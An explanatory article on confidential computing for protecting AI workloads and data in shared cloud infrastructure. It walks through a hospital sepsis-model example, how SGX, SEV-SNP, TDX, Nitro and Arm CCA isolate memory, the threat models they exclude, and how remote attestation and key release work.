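# Confidential computing for isolating AI tenants in cloud analytics services

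## What is confidential computing, and whom does it keep out?

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for running a program on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner read or alter the data. The processor reserves part of the memory for the program and blocks everything else on the machine from accessing it, including the operating system, which normally controls the machine. Cloud providers offer confidential computing to organisations with sensitive or regulated data, and some GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, have supported it since 2022.

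Suppose a hospital wants a model to search its patient records for early signs of sepsis. A software company owns the model and runs it on servers rented from a cloud provider. The hospital doesn't want either company to keep a copy of the records, and the software company doesn't want anyone to copy its model. The hospital and the software company are both tenants, meaning customers who put their data, model or code on infrastructure they share with other customers. The host is the cloud provider's side of the machine, which covers its system software, boot firmware and administrators.

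The hospital can encrypt the records on disk ("at rest") and as they cross the network ("in transit"), and most organisations already do both. But an ordinary program cannot compare or add encrypted numbers, so the server has to decrypt the records before the model can read them. Intel says in a white paper on AI workloads that data must be decrypted in system memory both for training a model and for inference, which means running the finished model. While the records are decrypted and "in use", whoever controls the machine can copy them.

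### Ordinary isolation, and a failure of it

Cloud providers separate their customers from one another, usually with virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines on a server and divides the hardware among them. Many AI services use containers, which are lighter. A container packages an application with its files but shares the core of the operating system with other containers on the same server.

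Either way, the separation depends on the host's software having no serious security flaws, and it doesn't protect tenants from the host itself. Reshetova and Bilbao write in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, that the host has traditionally had unlimited access to the data of the virtual machines it runs.

In July 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz disclosed a vulnerability of this kind under the name *NVIDIAScape*. The flaw was in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that connects containers to GPUs. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host with full administrator rights. This helper accepted settings from the container's image, which the customer writes, so a customer could prepare an image that made the helper run the customer's code. On a shared GPU server, that code would have had full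 access to the machine, including every other customer's data and models.

The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. Wiz reported it to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025 at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. NVIDIA issued a security bulletin on 15 July, giving version 1.17.8 as the fix. Wiz demonstrated the flaw by running only a harmless command on a test host. The public record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, includes an assessment dated 18 July in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

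Wiz sells tools for finding such flaws, so its talk of "systemic risk" deserves some skepticism. But this was the second escape of its kind that Wiz had found in the same toolkit in about a year, and its researchers had earlier used similar flaws to reach customer data at the hosting services Replicate and DigitalOcean. They advise putting at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, around each customer rather than relying on containers alone. That would help protect the hospital from other customers, but it wouldn't reduce the access that the cloud provider's administrators have.

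### The trusted execution environment

Confidential computing protects a tenant from the host's administrators by removing the host from the trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. In an ordinary cloud, the TCB includes nearly the whole machine. Confidential computing reduces it to the processor, its firmware and whatever the tenant runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-enforced environment whose memory and code the host cannot directly read or alter. An enclave is a TEE that protects part of one application, while a confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system.

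The usual definition of confidential computing comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a Linux Foundation project of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Its *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) describes the field as protecting data in use by "performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Outsiders must be unable to see or change the data inside, or to change the code. The code needs protection because someone could replace a hospital's model with a faulty one even if the patient records stayed secret.

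The definition requires hardware because no layer of software can be safer than the layers beneath it, and the hypervisor sits beneath everything a tenant runs. The consortium added the word "attested" in November 2022. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what a TEE has loaded, so that the hospital can check it remotely before sending any records. Companies commonly move their ordinary virtual machines into CVMs and never check the attestation. This gives them a real hardware barrier, but in *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) the consortium says it does not meet the definition of confidential computing. Nothing in such a setup would withhold the data if the barrier were missing or out of date.

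Homomorphic encryption could also protect the hospital's data in use, because it lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which exists to promote TEEs, rates its speed as low, compared with medium to high for a typical TEE. The consortium also notes that homomorphic encryption cannot by itself prove that the computer performed the right operations, and that the two methods can work together.

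TEEs can leak information through side channels, which are effects of a computation other than its output, such as its timing or memory access patterns. For instance, if a program does an extra step for every 1 in a secret binary number, its running time reveals roughly how many 1s the number contains, even if the memory is perfectly protected.

TEEs began on phones, and a mobile-industry standard formalised them in 2006, although phone designs such as Arm's TrustZone offer no remote attestation of the code they run. Intel brought enclaves to its PC processors in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which required developers to split an application into a trusted and an untrusted part. Because SGX required this rewriting, ran large or input-heavy workloads slowly and did not support GPUs, the industry moved towards protecting whole virtual machines. AMD had already introduced Secure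 Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in 2016 and added protection for the processor's registers in 2017. It described the current version, SEV-SNP, which also guards against tampering with memory, in a January 2020 white paper and released it in server chips in 2021. Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), reached selected cloud providers in 2023. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with the H100, starting in 2022.

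### Five parties a tenant may distrust

Whether this helps the hospital depends on whom it is worried about. The table lists the designers' claims for CVMs.

| Party | What it might do | Do the designs claim to exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant | Break out of its own container or virtual machine; infer secrets from shared hardware | Yes for reading or altering memory; only in part for side channels |
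| Host software and administrators | Read memory, alter it, or replace the program before it starts | Yes, if the tenant checks attestation; only in part for side channels |
| Someone with physical access | Remove memory chips, tap or manipulate the memory wiring, probe the processor | In part, and the line differs by vendor |
| The service's own developer | Write a program that leaks or keeps the data | No |
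| The chip maker | Ship a flawed or compromised chip; misuse the keys that vouch for it | No |

AMD and Intel claim broad protection against other tenants and the host. AMD's SEV-SNP white paper (2020) treats the hypervisor, boot firmware, device drivers, attached devices and all other virtual machines as malicious and possibly working together. Earlier versions of SEV had assumed that the hypervisor was buggy but not malicious. Intel TDX likewise lets a tenant exclude the cloud platform's firmware, software, devices and operators from the trusted computing base (TCB). Both companies are describing aims, and AMD says on the first page of its paper that readers should take each description as a goal and not as a guarantee.

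The aims are more modest for side channels. AMD leaves several kinds for developers of the software inside the CVM to address, and Google did not assess leaks through memory access patterns in its security review of TDX 1.5.

How far a tenant should believe the claim about the host depends on whether it is worried about a buggy host or a hostile one. Reshetova and Bilbao stress that putting the host outside the TCB does not imply that anyone at the cloud provider is hostile. Host software is large enough to have many bugs, and a tenant is safer when fewer of them can harm it. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, accepts this argument in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) and recommends enabling CVMs wherever they are available. But it judges the technology insufficient against an administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack, because researchers have repeatedly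 bypassed it over ten years. It advises users with that worry to find a provider they trust or run their own hardware. ANSSI's position seems the more useful guide for the hospital, since it was judging deployed products and their record, while the vendors were setting out a design.

Published limits on physical attacks do not agree with one another:

- The Confidential Computing Consortium counts "basic" attacks as in scope, among them extracting data from chilled memory chips and monitoring the memory bus (the wiring between processor and memory). It excludes long or invasive work on the chip itself.
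- AMD claims protection when someone analyses memory chips offline, and none when someone manipulates the bus while the CVM is running.
- Intel claims that TDX also resists several forms of live interference with memory, but not the replay of old memory contents.

When researchers reported an attack that needed access to the motherboard, AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack fell outside its published threat model. A tenant who relies on SEV-SNP therefore also relies on the data centre's physical security and staff.

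In the hospital's case the developer is the software company, and the hardware does not directly protect the hospital from it. If the company's program secretly sends a copy of each record to the company's own server, the TEE will still shield that program from the host as it would any other program. The Confidential Computing Consortium states explicitly that the TEE protects against threats from outside it and does not cover vulnerabilities in the operating system, utilities or application inside it. Attestation lets the hospital insist on one particular version of the program, but somebody still has to read that version and decide whether it is safe.

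The same limit applies to the NVIDIA flaw. If each customer's containers had run in a separate CVM, an intruder with full rights on the host would have found the other customers' memory encrypted. But if a service had put many customers' containers in a single CVM, the intruder would have been inside it too, where the encryption would not have hidden their memory.

The same company can also appear in more than one row of the table. ANSSI observes that cloud providers often supply the firmware that starts a CVM, and that tenants typically have no control over it. A provider that supplies this firmware has written part of the trusted code, so the hospital has to trust the provider as a developer even though it has excluded it as a host.

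The chip maker stays in the TCB because attestation depends on its keys. An attestation report is convincing only if nothing but a genuine processor could have signed it. A manufacturer that kept copies of the signing keys, or a government that forced it to hand them over, could produce convincing reports for a machine with no protection. Independent certification might make up for some of this. As of October 2025, according to ANSSI, none of the main processor platforms for confidential computing had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. Trust in them rested on the vendors' documentation and on outside researchers looking for vulnerabilities.

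The table has no row for availability because none of the designs guarantees it. The host still controls how much processor time, memory and network capacity each CVM receives, and it can stop one at any time. Intel states that protecting a tenant from denial of service by the hypervisor is not an objective of TDX. AMD explains that a malicious hypervisor can always refuse to run a guest. The provider also needs the power to stop a tenant, since otherwise a single customer could take over a shared machine and keep it. The cloud provider can therefore switch off the hospital's model even if it cannot read the records the model uses, and the hospital needs a contract or a second provider to guard against that.

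## How does a processor keep one tenant's memory private?

A processor keeps a tenant's memory private by encrypting data on its way to the memory chips and controlling which software may read, write or rearrange each piece of memory. Both are necessary. Data sits unencrypted in the processor's caches, which are small, fast memories inside the chip, so only access control protects it from other software there. Encryption protects the data if someone removes a memory module and reads it on another machine, where the original processor's access controls don't apply.

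Access control is awkward in a cloud because the host has to allocate memory among tenants. Processors divide memory into pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and find them using lookup tables called page tables. A virtual machine needs two sets of these. The tenant's operating system keeps one set, which translates a program's address into an address within the virtual machine. The hypervisor keeps the other, which translates that address into a real location in the memory chips. The hypervisor can make an address the tenant is using point to a different page by editing one entry in its tables.

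*AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists attacks that a hostile hypervisor can make on a tenant's memory without breaking any encryption. It can swap one page for another, restore an old copy of a page, map two of the tenant's addresses to the same page, or overwrite a page with junk. AMD's first two versions of SEV encrypted memory but prevented none of these attacks, and researchers demonstrated practical attacks on both versions.

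### The encryption formula and its weakness

Intel and AMD both use AES, a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. An engine in the memory controller, the part of the processor that connects to the memory chips, encrypts each 16-byte block as it leaves and decrypts it as it returns. Recent server chips from both companies use AES in a mode called AES-XTS, and AMD's older SEV-SNP chips use a close relative. The standard formula for one block is:

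C = E(K₁, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where T = E(K₂, a) ⊗ αʲ

- P is the block of plaintext and C is the resulting ciphertext.
- E(K, X) means the AES encryption of X under the key K. The processor holds two secret keys, K₁ and K₂.
- ⊕ compares two blocks bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.
- T is the "tweak", a mask that depends on where the block is stored. The processor encrypts the memory address a, then multiplies the result (⊗, in a finite field of 2¹²⁸ elements) by a fixed constant α raised to the power j, which is the block's position within the unit stored at that address.

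Because T depends on the address, the same plaintext gives different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula depends on time. If a program writes P to an address, overwrites it, and later writes P there again, the keys and T are unchanged, so C is the same both times. Writing a different value there always gives a different C, because AES never turns two different inputs into the same output under one key. Anyone who sees the block's ciphertext at two different times can therefore tell whether its contents differ, and the host can sometimes work out the contents from the pattern of changes.

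Decryption reverses the formula, giving P = D(K₁, C ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where D is AES decryption. If someone puts last week's C back at the same address, it decrypts to last week's P with no error. If someone changes a few bits of C, it decrypts to 16 bytes of junk, also with no error. AES-XTS by itself therefore provides neither integrity (detecting or preventing changes to the data) nor replay protection (detecting or preventing the return of old copies). *YAVIN* (2026), a paper on encrypted computing inside memory chips, lists both gaps among the mode's limits.

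Designers accepted these weaknesses because the alternative takes extra memory and work. Making the ciphertext differ each time requires an input that changes with every write, such as a counter. The processor would need the same counter value to decrypt, so it would have to store a counter for every small piece of memory and fetch it on each read. It would also have to stop anyone from restoring an old counter along with the old data. With AES-XTS, the ciphertext takes up no more room than the plaintext, and the tweak needs only an address the processor already has.

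Intel does use counters to protect enclave data as it crosses the link between two processors in the same server. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme, which protects the data against eavesdropping, tampering and replay. Data doesn't stay on the link, so the hardware doesn't have to keep a counter for every location in memory.

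### Intel SGX and the loss of its integrity tree

Under Intel SGX, the processor reserves a region of memory for enclaves and records which enclave owns each page. The host's operating system still manages the page tables, but the processor checks every access against its own record and blocks access by any program outside the enclave. All the enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. Johnson and colleagues explain that encryption protects enclave data only after it leaves the processor, and that the access checks alone isolate enclaves from one another.

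The first version of SGX, for PCs and small servers, also detected physical tampering and replay, using an integrity tree. For each small piece of enclave memory, the processor kept a counter that increased with every write and a short authentication code computed from the data and the counter. An attacker could still try to restore old copies of all three, so the processor protected groups of counters with further counters, level by level, up to a top level stored inside the chip. An attacker who could alter only the memory chips could not roll back the top level, so the old copies would fail the check.

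This was strong protection, but it used a lot of memory and time. Each extra level of the tree multiplied the memory it could cover by eight, and the processor might have to fetch several levels to check a single read. *SecScale* (2024), a proposal for a faster tree, reports that these overheads limited early enclaves to between 128 and 256 megabytes. Going from 128 megabytes to the 512 gigabytes of a large server would take four more levels. Meanwhile, developers had begun to put whole applications inside enclaves, and these needed far more memory than Intel had planned for.

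Intel removed the tree when it brought SGX to large servers in 2021, and those chips encrypt enclave memory with AES-XTS alone. This reduced the slowdown to a small delay on each memory access. According to Johnson and colleagues, both versions give enclaves secrecy, integrity and replay protection against malicious software. Against physical attacks, the server version gives no integrity or replay protection. It keeps data secret from an attacker who sees the ciphertext only once, but not from one who watches it change, as expected from the formula. Researchers later exploited this gap with interposers, circuit boards placed between a memory module and its socket.

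Removing the tree also created a need for another defense against software attacks that use aliasing, where two addresses lead to the same physical memory. A malicious host could set up an alias outside the reserved region and use it to alter an enclave's page without triggering the usual check. The tree would have detected the change. On the server chips, Intel instead used a spare bit in the error-correction data to record whether an enclave had written each piece of memory. An ordinary program that reads a piece written by an enclave gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a piece that wasn't written by an enclave, the processor treats it as an attack and disables SGX. The bit can't reveal an alias between two addresses that are both inside the reserved region, so trusted firmware checks for those when the machine starts.

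### AMD SEV-SNP and the reverse map table

AMD SEV-SNP gives each confidential virtual machine (CVM) its own encryption key. The AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm-based security co-processor on the same chip as the main cores, runs its own firmware and starts before those cores do. It generates a random key for each CVM and loads it directly into the memory controller, so the hypervisor never has access to it. Each memory access carries a tag that identifies the CVM, and the controller uses the tag to choose the key. According to Asad and colleagues, a chip typically has a few hundred tags. To run more CVMs than that, a host has to deactivate one before it activates another.

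The CVM's operating system marks each page as private or shared. The processor encrypts private pages with the CVM's own key. The CVM uses shared pages for network and disk traffic, and the host can read them, so the tenant's software has to encrypt sensitive data before putting it there. SEV-SNP also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers whenever control passes from the CVM to the hypervisor.

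Under SEV-SNP, the hypervisor keeps its page tables, which map addresses to locations in memory, but the processor checks the result against AMD's reverse map table. For each location, this table records the owner and the address at which the page should appear. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that each 4-kilobyte page has a 16-byte entry, so the table takes up 4 gigabytes for each terabyte of memory. When a CVM accesses a private page, the processor looks up the entry and blocks the access if the owner or address doesn't match. The processor also checks every write by the host. It doesn't check the host's reads, because the host would see only ciphertext.

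The host still has to assign pages to CVMs, so AMD provides an instruction for doing this. The instruction always marks the page as "not validated", and only the CVM can change that mark. Suppose the host assigns a second page to an address that the CVM is already using, then edits its own page tables so that the address points to the new page. The owner and the address would both match, but the new page would not be validated, so the CVM would get an error the next time it used the address. The CVM's operating system has a record that it already validated that address, so it can detect the host's interference and shut down.

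This works only if the CVM's operating system never validates the same address twice. If it accepted the new page, the host could switch between the two pages at any time. AMD suggests in its 2020 white paper that the operating system validate all its memory at startup and accept no more after that. If the operating system does this, a CVM that reads a private page should get either the value it last wrote or an error. AMD extends this guarantee to pages that the host moves out to disk. The security co-processor records an authentication code and the page's address, and checks both when the page comes back.

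The slowdown is small for work that stays in memory. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, citing an AMD publication, reports that AMD's third-generation server chips run about 4% slower on a general processor benchmark and about 2% slower on each of the Java and option-pricing benchmarks. According to the article, copying data through shared pages can significantly slow programs that do a lot of input and output.

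### Intel TDX and its trusted module

In Intel TDX, the page tables for private memory are managed by the TDX module, software signed by Intel, instead of the hypervisor. The module runs in a special processor mode and occupies memory that the hypervisor can't access. The hypervisor still decides when each CVM runs and which physical pages it gets, but it has to call the module to make the changes. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), the report of a nine-month review by Google, describes the module as in effect a second hypervisor between the tenant and the host.

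Each CVM has two sets of these tables. The module manages the secure page tables for private memory, and it allows a private page to appear at only one address in one CVM. The hypervisor manages the tables for shared memory, which have no security guarantees.

Processor cores keep copies of recent page-table lookups to save time, so a core could keep using a page after the module has removed it from the tables. To prevent this, when the hypervisor requests a page back, the module first blocks new lookups and records the current "epoch", a number it raises from time to time. It releases the page only when every virtual processor that was running in that epoch has stopped and cleared its old copies.

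TDX selects encryption keys using key identifiers, numbers in the top bits of a physical memory address. Each CVM has its own identifier. The processor reserves a range of identifiers for TDX and rejects them in addresses from any other software (Intel, 2026). When a CVM uses a private page, the processor itself adds the CVM's identifier to the address. When the CVM uses a shared page, the processor removes any private identifier from the address. The hypervisor therefore can't get a tenant's data decrypted by putting the CVM's identifier in its own page tables.

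TDX can protect integrity in two ways. In the simpler one, "logical integrity", the hardware stores an ownership bit for each cache line, the unit in which data moves between processor and memory (64 bytes on these chips). The bit shows whether the last write used a private key identifier. If ordinary software writes to the line, the bit changes, and the next read by the CVM produces an error.

Aktas and colleagues found that a privileged attacker could switch off the memory's error correction in a pre-release version of TDX. Flipping one bit in a memory chip would then have been enough to defeat the single-bit check. Intel fixed this before release by locking the relevant settings and verifying them at startup.

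The stronger option, "cryptographic integrity", adds a 28-bit authentication code to each line. A random change to the data has about a 1 in 270 million chance of passing the check. Intel offers this mode from its fifth-generation Xeon chips onwards and says it adds protection against attacks that use aliases. It makes the memory less reliable, because the codes take up space otherwise used for correcting errors.

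Even this mode doesn't protect against physical replay, which Intel excludes from its claims for TDX. The processor computes the code from the encrypted data, the tweak, some status bits and a secret key. It doesn't use a counter, so someone who controls the memory wiring could restore an old line together with its old code, and the two would still match.

### One page under attack

Suppose one page of the hospital's data holds a patient's blood lactate, which often rises in sepsis. The reading is 1.1 at 8 a.m. and 4.6 at noon. A hostile host tries to read the page, then map it into another virtual machine it controls, and then restore the morning's copy so that the model does not receive the noon reading.

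If the host reads the page, SGX returns a fixed value unrelated to the data. TDX does the same, because the ownership bit shows that the page belongs to a CVM. Under SEV-SNP, the host gets the ciphertext. Newer AMD chips can prevent this with a feature called ciphertext hiding, which the tenant can require when the CVM starts.

Next, the host points another machine's page tables at the page. With SGX, the other machine would be a second enclave, and the processor blocks its access because the page has a different owner. SEV-SNP also blocks a second CVM for this reason, after checking the reverse map table. The host could reassign the page to the second CVM, but that CVM has a different key, so the lactate reading would decrypt to junk. Under TDX, the module won't add a page to one CVM's secure tables while another CVM is using it. The host controls the second CVM's shared tables and can put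 the page there, but a read through them returns only the fixed value.

Restoring the morning's copy is harder for the host, because it has to save the ciphertext at eight o'clock and write it back after noon. On an older AMD chip, the host can save the ciphertext, but the reverse map table blocks the write. If the host takes the page back, writes the old data and assigns the page to the CVM again, the page is no longer validated and the CVM gets an error. Under TDX, the host never obtains the ciphertext. It can overwrite the page, but this changes the ownership bit, so the CVM gets an error instead of the old reading. SGX stops the host from writing to enclave memory directly, and a server chip disables SGX if an enclave reads data that the host has written through an alias.

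All three designs therefore stop a host that is limited to software attacks. They protect less well against someone who records the signals on the memory wiring at eight and replays them after noon. Only the first version of SGX, with its integrity tree, was designed to detect this replay. On current Intel and AMD server chips, the model could read the old value, 1.1, again without any error.

### Two other designs

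Amazon's Nitro Enclaves work on a different principle. A tenant splits off some of the processor cores and memory from its own virtual machine to create a second, isolated one. The new machine has no disk, network connection or login, and communicates only with the machine it came from. This protects sensitive data from the tenant's own administrators and from flaws in the rest of its software. However, Amazon's hypervisor enforces the separation and Amazon signs the attestation, so the tenant still has to trust Amazon. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to the hypervisor, but the hospital would have to take that on trust.

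Like TDX, the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) protects whole virtual machines, which it calls realms, and uses a small layer of trusted firmware to manage their page tables. The hardware also checks a table that separates realm memory from memory used by ordinary software. Unlike AMD's reverse map table, this table doesn't record which realm owns a page, so the firmware has to keep realms apart. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that realms can run unmodified operating systems and support remote attestation, but it counts only TDX and SEV-SNP as mature enough for production.

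The table compares the designs. "Software" means attacks by the host's software, and "physical" means attacks on the memory chips or wiring.

| Design | Unit protected | Trusted computing base | Integrity | Replay protection | What the host still manages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, first version | Part of an application | Small: processor, enclave code | Software and physical | Software and physical | Running time, page tables |
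| SGX, server version | Part or all of an application | Small to medium: processor, startup firmware, enclave code | Software only | Software only | Running time, page tables |
| SEV-SNP | Virtual machine | Large: processor, co-processor firmware, tenant's operating system and applications | Software only | Software only | Running time, its own page tables, assignment of pages |
| TDX | Virtual machine | Large: processor, TDX module and loaders, tenant's operating system and applications | Software; also physical in cryptographic mode | Software only | Running time, choice of pages, shared page tables |
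| Nitro Enclaves | Virtual machine split from the tenant's own | Large: Amazon's hypervisor and hardware, enclave code | Depends on the hypervisor | Depends on the hypervisor | Everything, since the hypervisor is trusted |
| Arm CCA | Virtual machine | Large: processor, trusted firmware, tenant's operating system and applications | Software; physical depends on the chip | Software; physical depends on the chip | Running time, choice of pages |

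### A small enclave or a whole virtual machine?

The argument for a small enclave is that a tenant can check it. If the enclave contains only the code that handles patient records, an expert might be able to read all of it. *TrEEStealer* (2026), a study of attacks on models inside TEEs, describes Intel's processor as the only part of the machine that a tenant using SGX must trust. With a CVM, the tenant also depends on a complete operating system, which can have millions of lines of code, and the hardware doesn't protect against flaws in that system.

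TDX also adds trusted code, and outsiders can't inspect all of it. Intel has published the source of the TDX module, but at the time of Google's review it had not published the firmware that checks the machine's memory settings at startup. Aktas and colleagues couldn't review that firmware and urged Intel to release it.

A CVM's advantage is that the tenant can run its existing software, whereas SGX required developers to split it. Many developers avoided the split by putting whole applications inside an enclave, but they lost much of the benefit of a small one. The hospital's model would probably come with gigabytes of data and many software libraries, which would not have fitted in an early enclave but can move to a CVM with little or no rewriting.

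SEV-SNP offers a middle option by letting a CVM be divided into four privilege levels. Code at the highest level can protect its memory from the tenant's own operating system. The hospital's software supplier could keep its encryption keys in a small program at that level, where an intruder who took over the operating system couldn't read them. Microsoft uses the same feature in its Azure cloud to run older operating systems inside CVMs, with its own software at the highest level. That makes moving to a CVM easier, but it puts the cloud provider's code back into the trusted computing base.

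## What does attestation prove?

Attestation proves to a remote party that a genuine chip has loaded particular software into a TEE, and it can link that proof to a cryptographic key. Without it, the hospital would have only the cloud provider's word that its records were going to a CVM rather than an ordinary virtual machine.

The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The attester is the system whose state is in question, here the CVM with the sepsis model and the chip it runs on. The endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the attester's hardware by issuing certificates for the signing keys in the chips. The verifier checks the attester's signed claims, which the RFC calls evidence. The relying party, here the hospital, uses the verifier's answer to decide whether to send anything.

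One organisation can fill several of these roles. The hospital could run its own verifier or use one offered by the chip maker or the cloud provider. If it uses the cloud provider's verifier, it again has to trust what the provider tells it.

### Measuring the software

A measurement is a cryptographic hash. The function SHA-384 turns a file of any size into 48 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same result. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash.

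A CVM needs more than one hash because it starts in stages. Startup firmware loads the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and the kernel loads the applications. Intel TDX records these stages in registers that software can add to but cannot reset. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, give the formula for each addition:

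R′ = SHA-384(R ‖ d)

- R is the register's current value and R′ is its new value.
- d is the data to record, usually the hash of the next component.
- ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end.

Suppose a register starts at R₀. The firmware records a hash b of the program that loads the kernel, and that program records a hash k of the kernel. The register then holds SHA-384(SHA-384(R₀ ‖ b) ‖ k). If the host supplied an altered kernel with hash k′, the register would hold a different value. The altered kernel could record more values once running, but it couldn't remove k′, and it would have to break SHA-384 to reach the expected value.

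This works only if each component records the next one before starting it, so the chain needs a beginning that the host can't change. In TDX, the platform hashes the startup firmware into a separate register while it creates the CVM. The CVM also logs every addition. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the value in the register.

Because hashing a whole disk at startup would be slow, Yang and colleagues use dm-verity, a Linux feature that builds a tree of hashes over the disk's blocks. The file containing the kernel also holds the hash at the top of the tree, so measuring that one file fixes the contents of the entire disk. The kernel can check each block when it reads it.

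AMD SEV-SNP measures a CVM's initial memory but has no registers for measuring later stages. Tenants who want to record those stages often use a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records measurements on ordinary PCs, and this can add another endorser. In an IETF talk, TU Dresden researcher Sardar (2025) asked who signs the identity key of the virtual TPM in Microsoft's Azure cloud and who owns the secret behind it. If the cloud provider does both, the tenant relies on the provider to vouch for part of its own service.

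### The signed report

The chip's attestation report, which Intel calls a quote, contains these main fields:

- the measurements
- the versions of the firmware that protects the CVM
- the CVM's security settings, including whether the host may debug it, which would let the host read its memory
- 64 bytes of "report data", which the software inside the CVM chooses
- a signature over all of the above.

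In simplified form, with M for the measurements, V for the versions, S for the settings and D for the report data, the signature is:

σ = Sign(AK, M ‖ V ‖ S ‖ D), where D = H(n ‖ pk)

AK is the attestation key, which signs reports. H is a hash function. The nonce n is a random number that the relying party picks for this one exchange, and pk is a public key belonging to the software in the CVM.

On AMD chips, the security co-processor's firmware derives the attestation key from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, a working document submitted to the IETF). A report's signature is therefore tied to both the chip and the firmware version. On Intel TDX, a special enclave called the Quoting Enclave signs the report. Both companies' hardware signs whatever 64 bytes of report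 data the software supplies, without interpreting them.

### Releasing a key to a CVM

Suppose the hospital has encrypted its patient records with a key K and stored them on the cloud provider's disks. It wants K to reach the sepsis model's CVM and nobody else. This is called key release, and it could go as follows:

1. The software in the CVM generates a public key pk and a matching private key sk, and keeps sk in protected memory.
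2. The hospital's key server sends the CVM a fresh nonce n.
3. The CVM requests a report with H(n ‖ pk) as its report data, and sends the report, pk and its log to the hospital.
4. The hospital's verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates up to the chip maker. It calculates H(n ‖ pk) for itself and compares the result with the report data. It also checks that the measurements are on the hospital's approved list, that the firmware is recent enough and that debugging is off.
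5. If every check passes, the key server encrypts K with pk and sends it. Only someone who has sk can recover K.

The host carries all these messages and can change them. If it replaces pk with a key of its own, the hash no longer matches the report data. If it sends an old report, the nonce is wrong. If it starts the CVM with a modified program, the measurements differ.

A verifier that skips a check loses the protection that check gave. In August 2026, the Cocos AI project, which makes a system for running AI workloads in CVMs, published an advisory that its verifier for AMD machines could accept a report whose report data was empty or missing. Such a report can have a valid signature and the right measurements but no connection to the key the client is using. Sardar and colleagues list the flaw's severity as 9.1 out of 10.

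### What follows from a valid report

If all the checks pass, the hospital can conclude that at some time after it chose n, a genuine chip with firmware V was running a CVM that started from software M, and that this software asked for a report containing pk. This conclusion also depends on the attestation key being secure, and researchers have extracted such keys and forged reports.

The further conclusion that only the CVM holds the private key depends on what the measured software does. The conclusion is reasonable if the software always generates its own keys and never exports them. But the chip doesn't check how the software generated the key. Sardar and colleagues give the example of CVE-2025-62626, a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make some forms of a random-number instruction return insufficiently random values while signalling success. An outsider might be able to guess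 a key made from such values, and the report would still be valid. The researchers don't claim that this has happened in any attestation product.

A valid report identifies the code, but it doesn't show that the code is harmless or free of bugs.

The measurements in a fresh report may not describe the CVM's present state. The nonce shows that the chip signed the report recently, but the measurements mostly record what the CVM loaded when it started. If an intruder exploits a bug an hour later and changes the program in memory, the measurements may stay the same.

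Enclaves have a narrower version of this problem, because their measurement doesn't cover the ordinary application that calls them. In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) point out that a tampered application can call a genuine enclave with altered inputs, or call its functions in the wrong order, while the enclave's attestation remains valid. They propose a background program that measures the application each time it calls the enclave. This greatly enlarges the trusted computing base by adding the machine's Linux kernel and boot software, which enclaves were designed to exclude.

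The report doesn't establish who holds the machine, either. A genuine chip running the same software can produce acceptable measurements in the cloud provider's data centre or in an attacker's workshop, and physical access makes some attacks much easier. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signature from the owner of the infrastructure, for instance through a TPM in the server. It argues that a cloud provider would not risk its reputation by physically attacking its own machines. The hospital would have to trust the provider again, but only to say where the machine is and to guard it.

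### From a hash to a program someone can judge

Step 4 above assumed that the hospital had a list of approved measurements. If the software company sends the hospital a 48-byte measurement and says it identifies the right program, the hospital can confirm that the CVM runs the program the company meant, but it still doesn't know what that program does.

Publishing the source code helps only if someone can connect it to the hash. Compiling the same source twice can give slightly different files because of timestamps or different tool versions. A reproducible build gives the same file, bit for bit, from the same inputs. Yang and colleagues build their operating system image this way. An expert can then read the source, build the program independently and check that its hash matches the one in the report.

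A transparency log addresses the risk that the supplier gives one customer a special version. The log is a public list of software releases that its operator can add to but cannot quietly rewrite. It usually stores the entries in a tree of hashes, so a client can check that a release is in a log of a million entries using about 20 hashes. If the hospital accepts only measurements that appear in the log, the company can't give it a special version without leaving a public record. The log doesn't stop anyone from publishing a harmful release, and outsiders have to compare the lists they receive to be sure the operator is showing everyone the same one. The log is still useful for closed-source software, because an investigator can later find out which versions existed. If the company doesn't want to publish its code, it could let an auditor inspect the code and confirm the hash.

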